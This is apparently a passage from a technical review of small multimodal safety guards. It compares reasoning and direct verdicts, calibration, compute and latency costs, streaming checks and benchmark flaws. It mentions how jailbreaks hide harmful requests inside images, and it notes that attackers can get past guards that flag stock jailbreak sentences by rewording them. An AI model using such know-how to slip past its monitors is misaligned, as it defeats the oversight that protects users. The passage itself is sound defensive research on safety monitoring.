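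In some cases, reasoning changes the verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured how likely it was to answer "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned its way to a wrong verdict. Averaged across the items that the models wrongly flagged, the probability also rose steadily during reasoning. Some rise in that average is expected because it includes only items that ended up flagged, but the single example shows that reasoning can lead a guard to make a mistake.

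Even so, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally improved overall accuracy. They compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off at test time, whereas Na trained separate models with and without reasoning. A guard that has learned to reason first may do badly when it can't, which could explain part of the disagreement.

### Scores stuck at 0 and 1

Reasoning also affects the scores that operators use to set a threshold. The usual measure of their calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Na measured an error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard. Rescaling all its scores with a single constant reduced this to 1.5%.

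Almost all of GuardReasoner-VL's scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, likely because the score comes from the probability of the verdict word, which the guard writes last. Once it has written several sentences about why a request is harmful, the word "harmful" is nearly certain to follow. The score then reflects how well the verdict fits the reasoning and no longer shows any doubt about the content.

Extreme scores do little harm at the default threshold, but they make a low false positive rate very hard to reach. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of unsafe items and 10% of safe ones, and 0 to everything else. To cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1%, the operator has to let through nine in ten of the safe items the guard flags, but no threshold can separate these from the unsafe items with the same score. Letting through nine in ten flagged items at random would cut recall from 80%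 to 8%.

Na found a loss of about this size in practice. At a 1% false positive rate, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. In Na's earlier text-only study, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items at the same false positive rate, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

Chegini and colleagues, most of them at Apple, found the same problem before either of Na's studies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on text examples with written reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without. The effect also appeared in QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model not trained as a guard, which caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

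The problem can be reduced without giving up reasoning. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot. Reasoning still did worse than direct answers overall. Averaging the scores from reasoning and direct answers matched or beat the better of the two, but Chegini and colleagues showed this on a different task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. Averaging also saves no time, because the model still has to write out its reasoning.

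### Ambiguous requests

Na accepts that reasoning may help with requests whose intent is unclear, and reports that GuardReasoner-VL's clearest advantages on text are on such requests. But these advantages are not large; on ToxicChat, for instance, GuardReasoner-VL scored 74.5% and ResponseGuard scored 72.8%.

A guard can handle unclear intent by writing the most plausible harmless reading of a request, then the most plausible harmful one, and comparing them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) starts from a text guard that does this. In the market stall example, the guard would argue first that the user wants the lamp and then that the user wants the handgun.

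Islam and colleagues then trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to do this without writing it out. They add 32 special tokens to the end of the request, with 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. Training pushes the vectors at these positions toward those the original guard computes as it writes. The network processes all 32 tokens in one pass, and LR-Guard then writes only a short verdict and the phrases that make a request unsafe.

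LR-Guard is about as accurate as the original and 19.4 times faster when each handles one request at a time. On the three benchmarks that match their training data, LR-Guard's F1 scores were 88.00% against the original's 87.23%, 88.87% against 89.10%, and 83.69% against 82.30%. Both guards have 8 billion parameters and handle only text, so we don't yet know whether the method works for images.

### Reasoning only when in doubt

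An operator can also save time by using written reasoning only for difficult items. *SingGuard* compares the guard's fast and slow modes with a hybrid mode. In the hybrid mode, the guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". It stops there if the probability of that word, relative to the other, is above a threshold. Otherwise, it reasons as in the slow mode.

| | Fast | Hybrid | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
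| F1, images | 90.60% | 90.99% | 91.19% |
| F1, images with text | 90.20% | 90.92% | 90.95% |
| F1, text requests | 87.40% | 87.64% | 87.90% |
| F1, text replies | 87.70% | 87.56% | 86.96% |
| Accuracy under changing rules | 71.95% | 73.83% | 74.15% |
| Seconds per item | 0.43 | 0.67 | 7.28 |

With a fixed policy, the slow mode scores less than one point higher than the fast mode on images and requests, and 0.7 points lower on text replies. Its largest gain, 2.2 points, comes when the policy changes. This fits the prediction in Na's text study that reasoning should help most when a verdict depends on several steps or a combination of rules.

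The hybrid mode keeps most of the benefit of full reasoning and takes about a quarter of a second longer on average than the fast mode. That small difference suggests that only a few percent of items go on to full reasoning. The method relies on the guard being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and Ant Group's team warns that the guard's confidence may be less reliable on unfamiliar content.

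After supervised training, the guard could stick to its opening "safe" or "unsafe" and produce reasoning that simply justified it. During reinforcement learning, the team therefore rewarded the final answer and excluded the opening word from the update, aiming to let the slow mode correct a bad first guess.

### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's text-only gpt-oss-safeguard models always reason from the operator's written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and has to label the text correctly under all of them. The 20b model got 43.6% of the items right and the 120b model 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

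These scores don't show how much the reasoning contributed, because OpenAI gives no score for a version without it. The ordinary gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained further to make the guards, also reason, but they scored only about 32%. The improvement of 12 to 14 points therefore came from training them to apply policies.

For complex risks, OpenAI suggests considering a classifier trained on labelled examples instead, because it can still perform better. Scores on ToxicChat are consistent with this. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reached an F1 of 79.9% and GPT-5 Thinking reached 81.0%, while Islam and colleagues list 82.21% for a classifier trained on ToxicChat's own examples. The tests differed, however, because OpenAI's models worked from a short policy that OpenAI wrote by hand.

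### How far can an operator trust the explanation?

Even if reasoning doesn't improve the verdict, an operator may want it as a record of why the guard blocked something. But OpenAI warns that its guards' reasoning can contain made-up content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the guards are supposed to apply.

With images, the guard can also describe things that aren't there. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, checked explanations of verdicts on memes. They used a language model to break each explanation into small factual claims about the picture, and a second model to check each claim against the picture. When they prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason before deciding, the pictures supported between 73% and 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset. They did not test GuardReasoner-VL, but Liu and colleagues trained its larger version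 from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The errors were most common in details that often decide whether a picture is harmful, such as an object's properties or what one person is doing to another. A larger model did no better, with 69% to 81% of its claims supported. More accurate verdicts did not always come with better explanations. On a set of memes about women, a method that lets the model zoom in on parts of the picture raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8%, but the share of supported claims fell from 80.6% to 74.1%.

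Some explanations described the picture correctly but gave the wrong reason, such as naming the wrong group as the target of a hateful meme. An auditor who checks only the verdicts would count these cases as successes.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for claims that the picture supports, and the share of supported claims rose to between 94% and 98%. The reward used the same checking procedure as the test, so part of this improvement may come from learning to satisfy the checker. Accuracy did not fall, which suggests that a guard can learn to describe pictures more faithfully without making worse safety decisions.

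An operator who needs explanations only for appeals or audits doesn't have to generate one for every request. LR-Guard can write out its reasoning afterwards, using the intermediate results it stored while processing the request. But it learned to do so by imitating the guard it replaced, and the text plays no part in the verdict. The text therefore shows an auditor what a reasoning guard would probably have written, which may not be why LR-Guard blocked the request.

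## What does screening add to cost and delay?

Even a guard that writes no reasoning has to process everything it judges, most of which is harmless. This processing takes computing capacity, which costs the operator money, and can keep users waiting. A high cost doesn't always mean a long wait, because a guard can do a lot of arithmetic in very little time.

### Counting the operations

A rough estimate of the computation needs only a model's active parameters and the number of tokens it processes. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

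operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Erdil (2025) uses this rule in *Inference economics of language models* to estimate the cost of running language models. The rule omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is a small part of the total when texts are short.

Suppose a guard with 3 billion parameters screens a model like Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. For a 1,000-token request and a 500-token answer, the larger model processes 1,500 tokens, which takes 2 × 10 billion × 1,500 = 30 trillion operations. If the guard reads the finished exchange once, it performs 2 × 3 billion × 1,500 = 9 trillion operations. The guard therefore adds 30% to the computation, although it has only 2.5% as many parameters as the larger model.

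If the operator also checks the request before the larger model answers, the guard reads the request twice. It then processes 2,500 tokens and adds 50%.

| Guard's parameters | Extra arithmetic, one check of the whole exchange | Extra arithmetic, input check and output check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6% | 10% |
| 3 billion | 30% | 50% |
| 12 billion | 120% | 200% |

The order of a guard's prompt can further increase the computation that screening requires. Shieldstral's prompt puts the question before the content, so the model has to process the content again for each question. Ten separate questions about the exchange would take 90 trillion operations, three times as many as the larger model needs to read the request and write the answer. A long policy that never changes takes less computation if it comes first, because the software can process it once and reuse the results.

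Smaller guards can also be much faster in practice. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a text-only guard with 0.3 billion parameters that processed up to 16.2 times as many items per second as larger guards on the same graphics processor. Its average F1 score on requests was within 1.7 points of the best guard's.

### Why the wait is shorter than the arithmetic suggests

Before a processor can use a model's weights, it has to load them from memory. Erdil assumes that loading and arithmetic overlap, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two:

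time per step = max(size of weights / memory speed, operations / arithmetic speed)

A processor like NVIDIA's H100 can load about 3 trillion bytes and perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second. At two bytes per parameter, the 3-billion-parameter guard's weights take up 6 billion bytes and load in 2 milliseconds. To read the exchange, the guard loads each weight once and applies it to all 1,500 tokens in parallel. This requires 9 trillion operations, which take 9 milliseconds. Loading overlaps with computation, so the whole check takes about 9 milliseconds.

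Writing is much slower, because the larger model produces one token at a time and loads its 10 billion active parameters for each one. This takes about 6.7 milliseconds per token, or 3.3 seconds for the 500-token answer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most of the processor's arithmetic capacity goes unused during that time. The guard's check adds 30% to the arithmetic but takes only 0.3% as long as writing the answer.

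The same calculation shows why reasoning guards are slow. Writing 238 tokens of reasoning would add only about 1.4 trillion operations to the guard's 9 trillion but would take at least 476 milliseconds, over fifty times as long as reading the exchange. All these times are lower limits that real systems exceed.

The operator's cost depends on how many requests the processor handles at once. A provider normally serves many users together, so each time the processor loads the weights, it produces a token for every conversation in the batch. On the processor above, Erdil's formula puts the break-even point, where arithmetic takes as long as loading, at about 333 simultaneous requests for a model that uses all its parameters. Little capacity is left over at that point, so any operation the guard performs takes time that the larger model could have used, and the guard's share of the cost moves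 towards its share of the arithmetic. It may not reach that share, because the processor must also load stored results for each conversation, and larger batches don't reduce the loading needed per conversation.

*PGuard* reports that, on fully loaded servers, adding a separate large guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model. The main model was apparently about as small as the guards, so the ratio is higher than it would be for a 122-billion-parameter system.

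### Before the answer starts

The simplest input check finishes before the larger model starts, so the user waits for the whole check. With ResponseGuard, this takes about 68 milliseconds for text alone and 156 with an image. The image adds the same delay to a two-word request as to a long one, so in the market stall example, most of the delay would come from the photograph.

An application can hide this delay by starting the guard and the larger model together and holding back the larger model's output until the guard finishes its check. If the larger model needs 300 milliseconds to produce its first word, a check of 156 milliseconds adds no waiting time. The larger model wastes some computation on requests that the guard then blocks, but not much if few requests are harmful. If the larger model can also take actions, such as sending an email, the application has to hold those back as well.

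A guard that reasons for ten seconds is too slow to check every message while the user waits. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company reduces this delay in its own products. Small, fast classifiers select which content to send to a slower reasoning model. In some cases the reasoning model runs in the background while the user sees the answer, and OpenAI can still intervene if the model finds something unsafe.

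### Checking the answer at the end or along the way

An output check can run once at the end or repeatedly during generation. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the delays from these two approaches, using a text-only guard with 4 billion parameters that takes 36 milliseconds per check. The comparison uses recorded answers averaging 160 tokens, replayed in 16 chunks of about 10 tokens each.

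If generation pauses for each check, the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues avoid most of this delay with a buffer. The larger model writes the next chunk while the guard checks the current one, and the application shows each chunk only after it passes. At 40 tokens a second, a chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready, and only the last check adds to the total time.

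The total delay is then the same 36 milliseconds as for a single check at the end, but the user sees the first words much sooner. The last column below is calculated from the chunk size and the time per check, at 40 tokens a second.

| When the guard checks | Added to the total time | First words appear after |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with the whole answer held back | 36 ms | 4.04 seconds |
| After each chunk, with generation paused | 576 ms | 0.29 seconds |
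| After each chunk, while generation continues | 36 ms | 0.29 seconds |

The buffer works less well with a very fast model. At 320 tokens a second, the larger model finishes a chunk about 5 milliseconds before the guard finishes its check. Together, these waits raise the total delay to 102.5 milliseconds. That is still short, but in the simulation the guard effectively has its own computing capacity. If the guard shares a processor with the larger model, each can slow the other down.

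*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) measures an extreme case, in which the guard is as large as the model it screens. The text model and the guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, each have 0.6 billion parameters, and they ran on a single graphics processor serving one user. The guard increased the time per token by 84% to 89% and used about 2 gigabytes of memory. Because it checks every token as it is generated, it loses the advantage of reading in parallel and has to load all its weights for each token, as the main model does. The same guard would add a far smaller percentage to the time per token of a much larger model.

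Zibakhsh and colleagues reduced the extra time to about 3.5% by building the detector into the main model, so the weights need to be loaded only once for both. Their detector caught almost as many unsafe answers as the separate guard did.

### Reading the same text again and again

Repeated checks can also multiply the amount of computation. Suppose the 500-token answer from the first example has 20 sentences, and the guard reprocesses the exchange from the beginning after each one. It then processes 25,250 tokens, which takes about 150 trillion operations, five times as many as the larger model performs.

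The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a guard that classifies whole texts with a streaming guard that processes each token only once. The developers ran the whole-text guard on the full answer so far after every 32 tokens, and its running time grew much faster than the streaming guard's as the answer got longer.

An operator can avoid the rereading without checking every token by storing the guard's intermediate results, so that each check processes only the newest sentence. The 3-billion-parameter guard then processes the 1,500 tokens once, which brings the total back to about 9 trillion operations. It also loads its weights 20 times during the answer instead of 500, which takes 40 milliseconds instead of one second. Unless the software also stores the picture's vectors, the guard may have to process the same photograph after every sentence.

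Stopping unsafe answers early offsets some of the computation the guard adds. Depending on the benchmark, Yu and colleagues' guard read an average of 5% to 27% of an unsafe answer before flagging it, and saved 64 to 451 tokens of generation. These savings matter little in ordinary use. If 1% of answers are unsafe and the guard stops each after a tenth of its length, the larger model in the first example saves about 0.3% of its operations, far less than the guard adds.

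### Hold the answer back or show it early?

An application that shows each token as soon as the model generates it adds no visible delay, but the user can read everything up to the point where the guard flags the answer. The application can then remove that text from the screen, but the user may already have copied it, and a program that receives the answer may have acted on it.

Holding back each sentence until the guard has checked it can stop a clearly harmful sentence from reaching the user, but it works less well when harm builds up gradually. If the guard flags the fifth step of a set of instructions, the user already has the first four. Only checking the complete answer before showing it avoids this, and the user then has to wait for the whole answer. That wait may be acceptable for a short reply or for an automated task that nobody is watching.

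An application can hold back a picture or video until it is finished and checked without changing much for the user, since a half-finished picture is of little use to most people. OpenAI nevertheless checks the output of its image generator and its video generator Sora 2 in steps, so it can block an unsafe result while the system is still producing it.

### How early can a guard stop a harmful answer?

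Na tested ResponseGuard by giving it answers one sentence at a time and stopping at the first score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished. The median stop came 7% of the way into the answer, and the guard withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. According to Na, the stops came early because harmful answers usually reveal their content in the first sentence or two. The guard also reads the request, so suspicious requests may have contributed to the early stops.

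The same procedure interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Few operators could accept that rate, though it would probably be lower in ordinary conversation than on test sets built around harmful topics. Raising the threshold to 0.56 hardly changed the results for harmful answers (94.3% interrupted and 87.5% of the text withheld), but Na gives no figure for harmless answers at that setting.

Checking an answer repeatedly as it streams gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 3.3% chance of a false alarm, ten checks would interrupt 28.5% of harmless answers. Real checks are not independent, because each one includes the earlier sentences, but a single high score still stops the answer. A threshold that works well for complete answers can therefore be too low for streaming.

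Training a guard on unfinished answers appears to help it catch unsafe ones sooner. Yu and colleagues trained their guard on partial answers as well as complete ones, with extra examples from around the sentence where the harm first appears. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, this raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. Across five benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point.

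Llama Guard 4 did much worse on Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes the larger model's written reasoning as well as its answers. It caught 30.8% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 27.1% of safe ones, compared with 4% to 12% of safe answers on the four public benchmarks. The benchmark favors Yu and colleagues' guard because they built its training data the same way.

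An operator can also set the threshold by deciding how many safe answers the guard may interrupt. Zibakhsh and colleagues did this for Qwen3Guard-Stream, using 1,703 safe answers to set the threshold and 813 unsafe ones to test it. When the guard could interrupt at most 5% of safe answers, it caught 84.7% of unsafe ones, typically 7 tokens after the harmful content began. At a 1% limit, it caught only 61.0%, and the typical delay grew to 17 tokens. The guard and the answers in this test were text-only, but the trade-off should apply to images too.

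*PGuard* measures how early a detector built into the main model flags unsafe responses. Of the unsafe responses the detector caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. These percentages leave out the responses it missed, so they aren't directly comparable with Na's 95.0%, which is a share of all harmful answers. For instance, if a detector caught 80% of unsafe responses, 86.3% of those would be 69% of the total.

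The length of the answer also matters, because a tenth of a 100-token answer is only a few words, while a tenth of a 2,000-token answer is about 150 words, enough for a dangerous instruction. *PGuard*'s analysis scores every token, but in normal use the detector can score every tenth token to save computation, which delays a flag by up to nine tokens.

### What the laboratories spend

A few published figures show what large AI companies spend on screening, which gives some idea of what an operator is willing to pay. Most of the figures are for text, and the companies' guards may be much larger than 12 billion parameters.

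Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) introduced a system that screens requests and answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and described the extra computation it needed as "moderate". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later put the increase at 23.7%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this overhead was one of the things that limited the system's practical use.

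Anthropic then tried a classifier that judges each answer together with its request. It cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. The version the company presented in January 2026 uses a lightweight detector inside the main model to decide which exchanges need the more compute-intensive check. Anthropic estimates that this version adds about 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

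The first example shows how such a large reduction is possible. If the 3-billion-parameter guard adds 30% when it screens every exchange, it adds only 1% when it screens one in thirty, provided that choosing those exchanges adds almost nothing.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else, not far below the overhead of Anthropic's first system. The 16% is a peak, because OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computation, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

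Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers that screen for biological weapons content came close to 5% of the total cost of running some of the company's models. The essay does not explain how this relates to the 1% estimate from the same month. Both figures can be right, because a guard of a given size takes a larger share of the cost when the model it screens is cheaper to run, and some models may still have used an older system.

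Amodei worries that even a cost of this size could tempt companies to remove their classifiers. A company that removes them saves money immediately, while the harm from an attack would fall mostly on other people. Amodei therefore doubts that voluntary action by any one company can solve the problem, and argues that government may eventually have to intervene.

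## How well do small guards score on benchmarks, and what do the scores hide?

Whether a guard is worth using depends on how well it separates harmful content from harmless content. Developers mostly measure this as F1 on public test sets, and the best small guards now score above 90% on some of them. But the same guard can score 78% on one test and 13% on another, and two teams that tested the same pair of guards ranked them in opposite order.

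### What the tests contain

Papers on multimodal guards repeatedly use the same few test sets. The sizes below come mostly from *SingGuard*, and the shares of unsafe examples mostly from *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a much larger collection for comparing guards.

| Test set | Items | Contents | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 1,000 | pictures with requests | 43% (whole dataset) |
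| SPA-VL | 7,530 | pictures with requests, and replies to compare | all requests |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 | jailbreaks that move the harmful part into the picture | 100% |
| VLSBench | 2,241 | unsafe pictures with harmless-looking requests | 100% |
| UnsafeBench | 2,040 | pictures alone | mixed |
| SingGuard-Bench | 56,340 | pictures, pictures with text, changing rules | 32%, leaving out changing rules |
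| Omni-UBench | 183,977 | text, pictures, sound and video | 78% |

Researchers built most of the older datasets to train or test chatbots, not guards. SPA-VL, for example, records which of two replies to a harmful request is better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeAtlas-VL* that this preference is not a safety label. The better reply may still be unsafe, so anyone who wants an F1 score on SPA-VL has to get safety labels from another source.

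MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench have a different problem, which is that every item is unsafe. That works for a chatbot, where the question is whether it refuses. A guard tested this way cannot raise a false alarm, so its precision is always 100% and the F1 formula reduces to:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

A guard that catches only half of the items scores 67%, and a guard that flags everything it sees scores 100%.

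SingGuard-Bench is harder to game by flagging everything, which would earn an F1 of about 48%. This is because 68% of its items, excluding the 2,000 with changing rules, are harmless but sensitive, such as medical, artistic or educational material. To build the set, Ant Group's team had language models propose 2,124 keywords for 78 narrow kinds of harm, then matched existing safety data to them. Where they found too little, they searched other datasets and the web. Some items split a harmful intent between a picture and a sentence, to test whether guards catch harm that comes from the two together.

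Several models then checked the label, category and explanation of every item, and the team kept only the items that passed. As with Shieldstral's training data, this filter probably also removed some hard cases, so scores on the remaining items may be somewhat too high.

### The same guards in different hands

Two papers from 2026 tested many of the same guards. *SingGuard* averages F1 over eight tests with pictures and text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues average it over seven, two of which use pictures alone. They also introduce SafeAtlas Guard, a guard in sizes from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

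| Guard | Parameters | VLGuard, run by Ant Group | VLGuard, run by SafeAtlas team | 8 tests, run by Ant Group | 7 tests, run by SafeAtlas team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard | 2 billion | 93.9% | – | 89.2% | – |
| SingGuard | 8 billion | 95.1% | – | 90.9% | – |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 2 billion | – | 93.9% | – | 79.1% |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 8 billion | – | 94.1% | – | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 7 billion | 90.3% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 73.6% |
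| LLaVAShield | 7 billion | 90.1% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 68.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | – | 88.2% | – | 69.8% |
| SafeGuard-VL | 7 billion | 52.2% | 45.3% | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 7 billion | 50.0% | 36.7% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 65.1% | 63.9% | 50.3% | 45.1% |

Each team's guard came first in that team's own comparison, as is usual in this field. In Mistral's tests, *Shieldstral* averaged 83.8% on VLGuard, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard's test set, ahead of 77.6% for the next guard. It lost only on LlavaGuard's test set, where LlavaGuard came first with 81.4%.

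The rows for guards that neither team built are more useful. On VLGuard, the two teams' results differ by at most two points for each of GuardReasoner-VL, LLaVAShield and Llama Guard 4, so the measurements are fairly repeatable, but the averages are not. On average, Ant Group's team found LLaVAShield almost 24 points better than GuardReasoner-VL, while the SafeAtlas team found it 5 points worse.

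Almost all of the reversal comes from the choice of tests. LLaVAShield scored between 96.5% and 99.6% on five of Ant Group's eight tests. Two of these are the request and reply halves of MMDS, a dataset from LLaVAShield's developers, and the other three are MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and a collection of jailbreaks. On the remaining three (VLGuard, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V), LLaVAShield averaged 71.1% and GuardReasoner-VL 71.5%.

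Llama Guard 4 shows how far a single guard's scores can spread. In *PGuard*, it averages 47.4% over eight image-text sets:

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| FigStep | 77.9% |
| VLGuard | 65.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 60.8% |
| SPA-VL | 53.5% |
| BeaverTails-V | 42.6% |
| HoliSafe | 33.7% |
| UnsafeBench | 32.6% |
| VLSBench | 12.9% |

Llama Guard 4 does best on FigStep, which prints a forbidden request as words inside a picture, and worst on VLSBench, where the words are harmless and the danger is in the scene. Its F1 on VLSBench is 12.9%, which means it caught about 7% of the items if all of them are unsafe. *SingGuard* reports nearly the same result, 11.6%. An operator who saw only the average would not know that the guard is decent at catching printed requests but close to useless when the danger is in the scene.

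The same guard can score differently when different teams test it. On UnsafeBench, Ant Group's team measured 48.5% for Llama Guard 4, 16 points more than Alibaba's team did. GuardReasoner-VL's developers report an F1 of 70.9% on harmful images for its 3-billion-parameter version, but the SafeAtlas team measured 64.4%. Differences in prompts and in how a program reads the guard's answer could explain these gaps. A lead of two or three points in a table assembled from several papers is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better.

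### What does size buy?

The cleanest comparison of small guards comes from Na, who trained two versions of SmolGuard on the same examples and the same family of base models, one with 500 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On replies without images, the larger one scored 78.59%, about one point above the smaller one's 77.67%. On replies about images, it scored 72.16%, more than four points above the smaller one's 67.80%. The smaller one still does well for its size, with an overall score of 74.75%, within two points of the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL.

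*PGuard* shows a similar pattern at larger sizes, but here the guarded system grows while the detector stays tiny. PGuard is built into that system and reads its activations. Alibaba's team trained three variants. The stateless one judges each position in the text separately, the EMA-attention variant adds running averages of what came before, and the GRU variant carries a small memory from token to token. The table gives F1 for guarded systems with 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters.

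| Variant | Image requests | Image replies | Text requests | Text replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 63.5 → 73.4 → 79.8% | 64.4 → 65.8 → 73.0% | 82.2 → 82.2 → 83.8% | 79.5 → 81.2 → 81.9% |
| EMA-attention | 74.1 → 79.6 → 80.2% | 77.2 → 79.5 → 75.2% | 83.6 → 83.2 → 83.5% | 83.3 → 85.3 → 83.9% |
| GRU | 73.5 → 77.0 → 74.5% | 79.8 → 81.1 → 80.5% | 83.6 → 84.6 → 85.1% | 86.0 → 86.3 → 85.7% |

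The pattern is clear for the stateless variant, which gains 16 points on image requests and less than 2 on text requests. EMA-attention gains 6 points on image requests but loses 2 on image replies, and the GRU variant changes little overall. Larger models may represent images better, and the simplest detector may benefit most because it has no other way to make up for a poor representation. Alibaba's team also trained each detector and set its thresholds separately, which adds noise to every comparison in the table.

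Among separate guards trained for the task, larger models score little better than smaller ones. *SingGuard*'s average on image-text tests rises from 89.2% at 2 billion parameters to 89.5% at 4 billion and 90.9% at 8 billion. The gap is small partly because Ant Group's team trained the smallest model to match the largest one's predictions. SafeAtlas Guard rises from 79.1% to 79.7% over the same range of sizes. In the SafeAtlas team's tests, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL beats the 7-billion-parameter version, 75.6% to 73.6%.

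Size matters more for models without guard training, but only when the difference in size is large. The general model Qwen3-VL scored 63.7% at 4 billion parameters, 64.9% at 8 billion and 81.7% at 235 billion on Ant Group's eight tests. The 2-billion-parameter SingGuard beat the largest version by more than 7 points. However, SingGuard was trained on material much like the test and Qwen3-VL was not, so this lead is weak evidence that a small guard detects harm better in general than a model a hundred times its size.

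### Practising for the test

Ant Group's team trained SingGuard on the training portions of several datasets, including BeaverTails-V, MMDS and UnsafeBench, and then tested it on the test portions. This is normal and fair because the test items were held out, but a guard trained this way also learns what each dataset's annotators count as unsafe. On UnsafeBench, the smallest SingGuard scored 77.8%, while GPT-5.1, a general model that newer versions have since replaced, scored 54.3%. On a set of hateful memes, GPT-5.1 led 87.8% to 84.7%. Since SingGuard's large lead on UnsafeBench did not carry over to the memes, it probably has more to do with UnsafeBench's labeling conventions than with a better ability to interpret images.

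PGuard's training data are even more concentrated. Of its 98,247 image-text examples, 78,247 come from SPA-VL. The GRU variant on the 9-billion-parameter model reaches 81.4% on SPA-VL's requests, 8 points above its average across the eight sets.

Jailbreak tests are especially easy to overfit because their wording is repetitive. Many MM-SafetyBench items use a stock sentence that asks for detailed steps for an activity named at the bottom of the picture. A guard can learn to flag that sentence without using the picture. *SingGuard* warns that guards trained on jailbreak templates already score close to the maximum on such tests, so a high average can hide this overfitting.

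Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a guard reacts to jailbreak wording even when nothing harmful is present. They took harmless pictures from MME, a general test of image understanding, and replaced the original questions with stock sentences from jailbreak datasets. The pictures, the sentences and their combinations were all harmless. MultiGuard, a lightweight classifier that reads a multimodal model's internal representations, had passed essentially all of the pictures with their original questions, but it flagged 84% of them with the jailbreak wording. This makes its detection rate of essentially 100% on MM-SafetyBench much less impressive, because the guard may be detecting the wording rather than the harm.

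GuardReasoner-Omni's 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions flagged 69% and 74% of these items, compared with about 20% of the original questions. OmniGuard, another family of guards with 3 and 7 billion parameters, flagged only 2% to 3%, so the failure is avoidable. Attackers can get past a guard that reacts to stock jailbreak sentences by writing different ones, though an operator might not mind the flags themselves, since ordinary users rarely write such sentences.

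A second test removed the harmful content by replacing pictures with blank ones and text with a repeated placeholder. MultiGuard still flagged 79% of the blanked image items, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general model without guard training, flagged 99%. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged none, so its tendency to over-flag jailbreak wording is a narrower fault than MultiGuard's, which extends to blank inputs.

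Wang, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned three general models on a separate part of their collection. The average scores of Qwen3-Omni-30B and MiniCPM-o-4.5 rose by 21.2 and 47.5 points on jailbreaks but fell by 12.4 and 30.7 points on the two tests just described. The training made both models catch more attacks, but also react more to things that merely resemble attacks. The third model, Phi-4-Multimodal, improved on both jailbreaks and the other two tests, though it had started out far less reliable than the others.

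### Three scores instead of one

Because a single F1 can't show this, *Omni-UBench* gives each model three scores out of 100. Safety measures how well it catches unsafe items, both plain ones and jailbreaks. Utility is its accuracy on ordinary harmless questions. Reliability is 100 minus the false positive rate, in percent, on the jailbreak-wording and blank-input tests. The combined score is their geometric mean:

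combined = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

The combined scores for GuardReasoner-Omni and MultiGuard below are calculated from this formula.

| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general, 311 billion) | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| OmniGuard (7 billion) | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
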